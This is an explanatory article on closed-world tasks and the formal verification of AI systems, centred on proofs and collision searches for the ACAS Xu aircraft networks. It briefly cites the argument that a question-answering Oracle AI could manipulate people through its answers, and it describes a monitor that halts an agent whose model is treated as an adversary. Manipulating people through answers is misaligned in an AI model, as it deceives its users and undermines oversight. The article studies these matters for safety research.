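# Closed-world tasks as a route to verifiable AI behaviour

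## Closed-world tasks and what can be checked about them

In a closed-world task, an explicit rule fixes in advance the possible inputs, the possible outputs or the acceptable answers. Multiplying two whole numbers of limited size is a closed-world task, but answering whatever people type into a chatbot is not. This matters for AI safety because most evidence about how AI systems behave comes from testing them on a sample of situations, which leaves their behaviour in other situations uncertain. When a task is closed, researchers can sometimes cover every case and so prove a claim about the system mathematically. However, someone must first define the task's boundary, and the proof covers only what falls within it.

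### The closed-world assumption

The term "closed-world" comes from logic and database theory. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Raymond Reiter (1977) distinguished the closed-world assumption, under which any basic fact that does not follow from the database counts as false, from the open-world assumption, under which it is unknown.

Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* gives the example of someone who looks in a timetable for a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, finds none, and concludes that there is no such flight. This is a closed-world reading. An open-world reader could conclude only that the timetable does not list one. The closed-world reading also allows a much shorter timetable. An airline that serves 50 cities could fly 2,450 direct routes, counting each direction separately. If it flies 200 of them, the timetable needs only 200 entries, and readers can infer that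 it does not fly the other 2,250.

The shortcut depends on the list being complete. Reiter pointed out that if nobody knew whether Air Canada flew from Vancouver to Chicago, the missing entry would produce the answer "no" when the correct answer was "unknown". The assumption can even produce a contradiction. If a database records only that a flight leaves from gate 1 or gate 2, neither gate follows from the record, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database without "either-or" facts of this kind (a Horn database).

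A timetable can be complete because the airline decides which flights exist, but nobody has that authority over what a kitchen contains. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reject the closed-world assumption for household robots because a robot's cameras give it an incomplete and ambiguous picture. If the robot has no record that a pot is metal, a closed-world checker treats the pot as non-metal and may let the robot microwave it. Their checker can return "unknown" as well as "safe" and "unsafe", and it asks the user when the result is "unknown".

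The designer of a closed-world task is in the same position as the airline. They can ensure that the list of inputs is complete by putting a component in front of the system that rejects any other input or rounds it to one on the list.

### The form of a claim

Write X for the set of possible inputs, Y for the set of possible outputs, and f for the system, which turns each input x into an output f(x). The specification R is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The claim to check is then:

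∀x ∈ X: R(x, f(x))

In words, the output is acceptable for every input in X, the declared domain of the claim. Often people care only about some situations, such as those with another aircraft nearby. They then attach a condition to the claim or, equivalently, shrink X to the inputs that meet that condition.

The form assumes that the same input always gives the same output, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. Franco and Gershenson (2026) note in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that one can treat the random bits as an extra part of the input. This makes the system deterministic again, but it also makes X much larger.

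Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) gives an example that fits this form exactly, a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. X contains 2^54 pairs of numbers, about 18 quadrillion, and R(x, y) holds when y is the product of the pair x. The set is finite, so in principle one could try every pair, but at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, that would have taken more than 10,000 years.

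If the circuit is a black box, a tester can only try a sample of inputs. Dijkstra objected that a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases, so testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million and a tester tries 100,000 inputs at random. The chance that every test passes is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90 percent. A tester who sees no failure in n random trials can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

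That is useful, and for many products it is enough, but it is only an average over the distribution the tester sampled. Real use may follow a different distribution, and an attacker will search for inputs that cause failures. Small failure rates also compound in systems built from many parts. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability of about p^N. For a thousand components at 99.9 percent each, that is about 37 percent.

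### Three ways to close a task

**Closing the inputs.** If X is small enough, one can run f on all of it and check R each time. This is input enumeration. It needs no understanding of how f works, and if the claim turns out to be false it produces the full list of failures. Whether it is feasible comes down to counting:

| Declared domain | Number of inputs | Time at a million inputs per second |
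|---|---|---|
| Gridded aircraft controller | 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 | under a second |
| Four numbers from 0 to 63 | 64^4 = 16,777,216 | 17 seconds |
| Pairs of 27-bit integers | 2^54 ≈ 1.8 × 10^16 | about 570 years |
| Ten-token prompts, vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000^10 ≈ 10^47 | about 3 × 10^33 years |

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) ran roughly a million inputs per second through a small collision-avoidance network on one processor core. They rounded the network's sensor readings to the 860,672 points of a grid. The second row is the test case from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained tiny language-model-style networks to pick the largest of four numbers. They chose four because it was the longest sequence for which they could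 feasibly try every input.

The last row concerns prompts of ten tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. A large language model processes far fewer than a million prompts per second, and real prompts often contain thousands of tokens, so checking them all would take longer than the table shows. Faster computers do not help much. A thousandfold speed-up would cut the multiplier from 570 years to about seven months, but the prompts that could be checked in the same time would be less than one token longer.

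Enumeration also requires someone to specify what counts as an input. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) doubt that anyone could define all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic, let alone all the ways they might behave.

When X has a clear definition but too many members to test one by one, the alternative is to reason from the internal structure of f. Dijkstra concluded that only an argument based on his multiplier's internal structure could cover so many cases, because it can deal with many of them at once. The same holds for neural networks, although their structure is much harder to reason about than that of a circuit that engineers designed.

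**Closing the outputs.** The inputs can stay open. If every output in Y is harmless in every situation, f cannot do harm through its outputs, and nobody has to examine f. This makes the approach attractive for systems whose inner workings are poorly understood.

The difficulty is showing that the outputs are harmless. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue that restricting a hypothetical AI, called an Oracle, to answering questions is not enough on its own, because a capable Oracle could manipulate people through its answers. One of their remedies is to limit how much information an answer can carry. A ten-bit answer has only 1,024 possible values, and a person could read all of them beforehand.

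Even a very short list of permitted outputs may not ensure safety, because harm usually depends on the situation. "Turn left" is good advice to a pilot in some circumstances and fatal in others. A designer can therefore let the set of permitted outputs change with the state of the world. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind about agents, which are language models that act through software. A monitor translates each proposed action into a logical formula and either lets the action run or halts the agent. By induction, every state the agent can reach is safe, because the starting state is safe and the monitor permits only steps from one safe state to another. The theorem treats the language model as an adversary, so the proof does not depend on the model's good behaviour. It does depend on human experts having written the initial axioms correctly and on every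 action passing through the monitor.

A proof about actions also normally relies on a close relative of the closed-world assumption, which Reiter called the frame default. It assumes that an action changes only what its description lists as effects. Painting a box, for example, changes its colour but not its location. If sending a certain email also triggers a payment that the description leaves out, a proof that emails are harmless does not cover the payment.

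**Closing the acceptable answers.** The third way is to require the system to supply a certificate with each answer, meaning evidence that a simple program can check. The user discards any answer whose certificate fails. This method puts no limit on the inputs and does not require f to be reliable.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with the problem of deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If they can, the colouring is the certificate, and a checker only has to go through the lines one by one. If they cannot, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, since the colours would have to alternate around the loop and an odd number makes that impossible. Anyone who has checked the loop can trust the answer, even if the program that found the loop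 is enormous and full of bugs.

The user gets a narrower guarantee than the claim above. It establishes that R(x, y) holds for this particular x and y, but does not cover the next question. A bad system can fail every time, leaving the user with no answers, though also no wrong ones. The approach also depends on someone having found a suitable kind of certificate. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred algorithms that produce certificates, but they say that for many problems nobody has yet found one. It is hard to imagine what certificate could show whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

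### What a verifier can deliver

A verifier is a program that decides whether a system meets its specification in every case of the declared domain. As Seshia and colleagues describe it, the verifier usually receives a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. It returns yes or no, and a no normally comes with a counterexample, a specific case in which the system violates the property.

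A verifier is sound if everything it marks as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true claim of the kind it handles. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program can be sound by marking nothing as proved, or complete by marking everything as proved. Soundness matters more for safety, because failing to prove some true claims is less dangerous than marking false ones as proved.

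Enumeration is sound and complete only for the implementation on which it is run. Many neural network verifiers model idealised arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, and Jia and Rinard warn that this mismatch can make a verifier's results wrong. They recommend enumerating on the same software that will run in the aircraft, or on an exact simulation of it.

For some open tasks, no verifier can be both sound and complete, however long it runs. Franco and Gershenson prove this for agents that can write and run arbitrary programs. Their proof centres on an agent that runs a harmless program p and then, if p finishes, runs a dangerous one. This agent is safe exactly when p runs forever. A sound and complete verifier could therefore confirm that a program never finishes whenever that is true, which computer scientists have known to be impossible since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

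The impossibility disappears if the agent's memory and running time are finite and bounded in advance. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Closing the world therefore makes an answer possible in principle, but computing it may still be as infeasible as the case in the last row of the table. This does not rule out proofs about particular agents or about agents with weaker tools.

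Every guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It typically includes the processor, operating system, compiler and verifier. McConnell and colleagues observe that a proof about a program strictly requires verifying the whole stack beneath it. Certificates help because a checker is usually much smaller than the program whose answers it checks, and so easier to verify.

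The last weak point is the specification, which may differ from what people wanted. No verifier can detect this difference, called the specification gap, because a verifier checks only against the specification. For some properties the gap is bound to be wide. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verifier for language models, acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Any verifier can therefore guarantee only that a text satisfies some checkable rule used in place of harmfulness. If the rule is a list of forbidden words, a harmful text that avoids those words passes.

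Seshia and colleagues run into the same problem with the part of a self-driving car that tells people from other objects, because it is unclear what its specification should be. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, such as requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This is much easier to state precisely, but a car that never moves also satisfies it.

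## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The gridded controller that Jia and Rinard enumerated is a variant of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Since 2017, researchers have used ACAS Xu's neural networks as a standard test for verifiers. The networks are tiny and have few inputs, but a mistake in one could contribute to a midair collision.

### The system and its networks

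Large commercial aircraft must carry an older system called TCAS, which engineers developed in response to midair collisions. For its intended successor, ACAS X, engineers model an encounter as a decision problem with uncertain measurements. A computer then works out which action best balances the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it advises only on horizontal turns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, list its seven inputs:

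- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed
- v_int, the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can stay on its course. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

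The developers first stored the best action for each situation in a lookup table, but the table took up more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Kyle Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to approximate it. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, so each network has five inputs. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It gives each advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. All 45 networks together need less than 3 MB.

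This saved memory but made the system harder to check. An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces answers for situations between the entries. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below about two in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

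### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. Each property gives a range for every input and a requirement on the scores. The ranges together form a five-dimensional box, which is the declared domain, and the requirement is the specification.

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that case the network must not advise "clear of conflict":

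1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. A ψ of about 3.14 means the intruder is flying in exactly the opposite direction. The property applies to 42 of the networks and excludes three, for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

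Property 8 applies to a single network, for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a τ of 100 seconds. The intruder is behind the aircraft, to its right, and flying in nearly the same direction. With so much time left, the network should either repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict":

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
⇒ the score for "weak left" or for "clear of conflict" is the lowest

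These boxes vary widely in size. The box for property 7, which requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, covers the whole range of all five inputs. The box for property 3 has about one forty-millionth of that volume.

The properties also require little, and Jia and Rinard call them a sanity check. In property 3 the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by less than three degrees in that time. A proof of property 3 therefore shows that the network recognises a head-on encounter, but not that the aircraft will avoid the intruder. Researchers who later included the aircraft's motion in their analysis found collisions.

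### Why the proofs are hard

The inputs are continuous, so a verifier has to reason from the structure of the network. Each hidden unit computes z, a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

For a fixed set of active units, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the network is a single linear function of its inputs. Linear programming, a standard technique, can quickly determine whether a linear function violates a requirement of this kind anywhere in a box. However, different inputs activate different units. With n units there are up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

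Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so this difficulty probably can't be removed in general. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. A fast method for any of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

Their proof turns a well-known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle is to set a list of variables to true or false so that they satisfy a set of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

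1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

then equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. A network can compute such an expression for each clause and add up the results. The total reaches the number of clauses only if every clause holds, so a verifier that can tell whether the total ever gets that high has also solved the puzzle. Since the inputs of a network are continuous, the construction includes a few extra units that rule out any input not very close to 0 or 1.

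The result concerns the worst case. Networks trained to steer aircraft do not encode logic puzzles, and many are much easier to verify than the number of combinations suggests.

### How Reluplex searched

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, by extending the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex searches the box for a counterexample, and if it rules out every possibility, it has proved the property.

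The simplest approach would be to check the combinations of active and inactive units one at a time. Reluplex delays this for as long as possible. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, which at first need not satisfy the ReLU function, and then repairs the violations one by one.

A network with two hidden units shows how this works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. This puts y outside its range, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5. Since y is the sum of the two units' outputs, it also raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which a ReLU cannot produce, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 as well. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5 and the second unit's input becomes −0.5. The second unit's output is still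 0, as it should be. Every rule now holds, and Reluplex has found an answer, x = 0.5, without considering the two cases of either unit separately.

If Reluplex has had to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two, with the unit active in one half and inactive in the other. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, which often fixes them as active or inactive too. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10 percent of the units, all the others were often fixed.

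They first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight easy questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two of the solvers answered none of the questions, two answered two each and one answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, and the slowest took it 93 seconds. Then they ran it on the ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time, excluding timeouts |
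|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead and flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
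| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
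| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

This was a large advance at the time, since earlier dedicated verifiers had only handled networks of 10 to 20 hidden units. However, Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so it could not guarantee that its proofs were sound.

The two refuted properties had different explanations. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the developers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, so the verifier had exposed a gap in the specification. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away.

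Katz and colleagues also measured how much longer a proof takes as the box grows. They tested five inputs for local robustness, which means that the network's advice stays the same when each of the five numbers in an input varies by up to δ. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds with δ at 0.01 and 14,560 seconds with δ at 0.1. Making the box ten times as wide in each direction made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. In a larger box, more units can be either active or inactive, so the verifier has more cases to separate.

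### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Most of the leading verifiers now start instead from bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. If each input x_i of a unit lies between l_i and u_i, the lowest value of the sum w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + b comes from using l_i where the weight w_i is positive and u_i where it is negative. The highest value comes from doing the reverse. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. This takes little more work than running the network, and it covers the whole box of inputs in one pass.

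However, these ranges can be much too wide. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1.5 for the same small network, with x between −1 and 1. The claim is true, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. But bound propagation gives ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) a range of [0, 1] each, so it gives their sum a range of [0, 2], which is too wide to prove the claim. It doesn't account for the fact that both units depend on the same x and so cannot both equal 1.

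Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y lies in [0, 1]. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every x, so the claim holds.

Branch-and-bound is the systematic version of this procedure. The verifier computes bounds for the whole box and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two, either by cutting the range of an input or by treating one ReLU as active in one half and inactive in the other. It then computes new bounds for each half, drops any half where they prove the claim, and splits the rest again. It can also stop early if it finds a counterexample. Simple bounds alone are sound but incomplete. With enough splitting, the method becomes complete for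 ReLU networks, although the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

The verifier therefore benefits from bounds that are tight enough to make splits unnecessary. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025, propagates linear expressions instead of plain numbers. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. In the small network this gives

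y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, so the proof needs no split. The linear expressions keep the connection between the two units, which the plain ranges lost.

In larger networks, slack remains at every unit that could be active or inactive, and it accumulates over the layers. α,β-CROWN reduces it by adjusting the slopes of its lower bounds (the α in the name) and by including the information from each split in the bounds (the β). It runs these calculations on graphics processors. Research on better bounds remains active. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, calls the guarantees from existing linear and semidefinite methods overly conservative and presents a method whose bounds are consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often exact.

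### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the verifiers on computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the latest competition, held in Lisbon. The previous year's results show how much the methods had improved.

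Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in that competition. The number is this high because the organisers now check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. The verifiers proved 139 of the claims and refuted 47, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Progress is clearest on property 7. Reluplex timed out on it in 2017, a verifier from 2020 needed 1.7 hours, and by 2025 the best verifiers needed less than two minutes. Part of this speed-up comes from faster hardware. MathWorks' tutorial *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now takes users of the engineering software MATLAB through the check.

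ACAS Xu was one of 25 sets of problems in 2025. Others concerned networks that index databases, predict power flows in an electricity grid, estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts or stabilise a drone. The properties included limits on a network's error and requirements that a larger input give a larger output. Many of the image problems were about local robustness, where the network must keep giving the right label when the pixels change slightly. α,β-CROWN's results on six of the sets show how much the difficulty varies:

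| Problems | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

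The number of parameters is clearly not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16, the largest network, though some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved fewer than two thirds of the problems for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The ones tested had only two or three layers, and the people who set the problems had replaced one of the usual components to make verification easier. They had also removed the images that a basic method could verify, so the remaining ones were harder than average.

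α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the competition's main track, or about 95 percent. That figure needs careful interpretation because the tiny sentence classifiers account for two fifths of the problems, and the main track contains only sets that at least half of the participating teams voted to include. All 124 unsolved problems involved image classifiers.

The proofs for the sentence classifiers cover only a small part of the system. A separate language model, which is not verified, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proofs apply only to a small network that sorts those lists into two classes, for example according to whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the researchers collected a set of paraphrases and drew the smallest box around the lists of numbers for those paraphrases. α,β-CROWN proved that the network classified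 everything in the box correctly in 433 cases and found a counterexample in 647. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a paraphrase that the researchers did not think of may lie outside the box.

Verifiers also make mistakes. One test set contained 50 false claims with well-hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but two other verifiers reported proofs of 12 and 18 of the claims. Another set used networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, much like the networks in Katz and colleagues' proof. Three verifiers solved all 100, which confirms that an NP-complete problem can be manageable at a moderate size. SobolBox, which relies on sampling inputs, gave 33 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

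All of these networks are small compared with language models. A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 700 times the size of VGG-16 and more than seven million times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Besides size, another obstacle to verifying language models is that nobody can write harmlessness as an inequality on a network's outputs.

### Rounding the inputs

Jia and Rinard avoid the difficulty of reasoning about ReLUs by adding a rounding step to the system. This leaves the network with only 860,672 possible inputs, few enough to enumerate.

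The grid has 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and 4 for each of the two speeds. Jia and Rinard chose it to match the lookup table they trained the network on, so rounding has no effect at the points in the table.

They could not use the original networks, because regulations prevented the developers from sharing the training data. Instead they generated a table with a modified version of an open-source relative of ACAS Xu and trained two networks of their own. The small one had five layers of 50 units and the large one had seven layers of 100. They compared their method with an existing verifier called ReluVal on property 9, which is usually among the slowest to verify:

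| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, property 9 only | 0.622 seconds | 171.239 seconds |
| Enumeration, the 60 grid points in property 9's box | 0.002 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 seconds | 0.866 seconds |

For the small network, ReluVal took only slightly longer than running the network on the entire grid. With the large network, ReluVal's time rose by a factor of about 275, while the time for the full grid only roughly doubled. Enumeration takes as long as running the network on every point, however complicated the interactions between its units are. A single run is also enough to check any number of properties, because the verifier can save the network's answers and check each property against them.

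The comparison covers one property and two networks, and it does not verify the networks that Katz and colleagues studied. Most of the ten properties could not be tested this way because they involve speeds or distances outside the new table's range.

Rounding adds only about 2 percent to the computing time, but the system can no longer respond to differences smaller than the grid spacing. The angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At the largest distance in the table, 56,000 feet, that is a sideways error of about 4,400 feet. The network also can no longer interpolate between the table's entries, which, according to Katz and colleagues, sometimes made it better than the table. Jia and Rinard consider the loss acceptable for this task because earlier simulations had shown that using the nearest table entry gives effective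 advice.

The small network recommended the same action as the table at 96.87 percent of the grid points and the large one at 98.54 percent, so even the large network disagreed with the table at about 12,600 points. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, for example where two advisories have nearly equal scores, but others may not be. Enumeration at least gives engineers the complete list, so they can examine every case or write further properties to sort them.

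The method works because the network has only five inputs. The grid has an average of about 15 values per input. With ten inputs at the same resolution, it would have about 6 × 10^11 points, which would take a week to check at a million points per second. With twenty inputs, it would take about ten billion years. Rounding related inputs together can shrink the grid somewhat, but not enough to make the method practical for images. A CIFAR-100 picture has 3,072 inputs, and even if each could only be on or off, there would be more than 10^924 possible pictures. Bound propagation can still prove claims about small regions around such a picture because it does not check points one by one.

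## From a verified network to a safe aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a single network, but an encounter between two aircraft can last for minutes, and the system issues new advice every second. Each turn the aircraft makes changes the intruder's distance and direction, which are inputs to the next run, and each advisory helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the whole sequence of runs, so a proof of safety has to cover the closed loop, meaning the controller and the aircraft it steers over time.

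A series of advisories can lead to a collision even if each one is sensible when the system issues it. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, modelled a pilot who responds three seconds late to advice to climb or descend. If the intruder is slightly above, the system advises a descent. But the pilot may still be following older advice to climb, and so rises past the intruder. The system may then advise a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. The aircraft can therefore stay near the intruder's altitude until the two collide. When they stopped the system from reversing its advice more than once, collisions were no longer possible in the model.

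### Working forward from the start

Julian and Kochenderfer divided all possible situations into small cells. For each cell, they used the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory the networks could give within it. Starting from the cells where an encounter can begin, they used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could occupy one second later, and repeated this until the set of cells stopped changing. If none of the sets found along the way contains a collision, the aircraft are safe for all future time.

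They proved safety in this way for two simplified systems of their own, one advising on climbing and the other on turning. The proof for the turning system required 74 million cells, 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 hours of processor time, even with the two aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second.

If the networks could give an advisory somewhere in a cell, the method assumes they could give it everywhere in the cell. This overestimates the possible advisories, so a proof of safety is trustworthy, but a collision in the model may not be possible in reality. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for position errors of up to 5 percent, they could no longer prove the turning system safe. Many cells then permitted both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the model included aircraft that kept switching between the two until they collided.

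### Working backward from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backward from collisions to study the original ACAS Xu networks over the full range of speeds. They defined a collision as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and having lost their vertical separation. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

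The assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real encounters are harder. If the system fails even under these conditions, better sensors or faster pilots would not fix the problem.

The search has four steps:

1. List all the collisions. Only relative positions matter, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east. They divide the aircraft's possible positions, headings and speeds, and the intruder's speeds, into small ranges. They combine these with the five possible last advisories and with two cases for altitude, constant or changing separation. Their first attempt had 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 pieces.
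2. Take one piece and go back one second. The last advisory fixes the rate of turn, so the equations of motion give the set of states from which the aircraft could have come.
3. Find out where the system would really have given that advisory. Cover the set with grid cells, round each state to the centre of its cell, and run the networks there. Five networks are candidates, one for each advisory that could have come before. Keep only the cells where a network gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
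4. Repeat from the cells that remain. If one of them is more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. If no cells remain, no encounter can end in that piece.

Suppose the intruder is 300 feet straight ahead, the aircraft are closing at 1,000 feet per second, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". One second earlier, the intruder was 1,300 feet ahead. If none of the five networks advises "clear of conflict" at that point, this history is impossible and the search drops it. If one of them does, the search goes back another second, to 2,300 feet. A history that survives 61 steps begins outside the system's range, so it is a real failure of the rounded system.

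If the search eliminates every piece, the rounded system is safe, because any path to a collision would have to end in one of the pieces, and the search would have traced it back. The calculation rounds only the networks' inputs, so the aircraft in it still move continuously.

When the search finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay has no collision, they halve the grid spacing and search again. They proved that this process eventually produces either a proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one. However, a proof for the rounded system does not apply to the original.

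### What the search found

The search usually needed less than a minute to find a collision that also happened with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four of them in detail, including some from later searches over narrower ranges of speed:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
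| 114 | 1,100 | The system turned the aircraft into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft kept turning right in the last few seconds, when stopping might have avoided the collision |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision |

In the second case, which is the most troubling, the intruder approached from behind. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the two aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. When the intruder was about 54,500 feet away, the system advised a right turn. It kept advising right turns for almost a minute, until the aircraft were 254 feet apart. Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by whether it reduces the total number of collisions in simulations. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some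 collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

The fourth case probably arose because the networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −π and π, and both of these values mean "directly behind". As the intruder crossed that line, the input jumped from one end of its range to the other, and the advice reversed at the same moment, although the intruder had barely moved.

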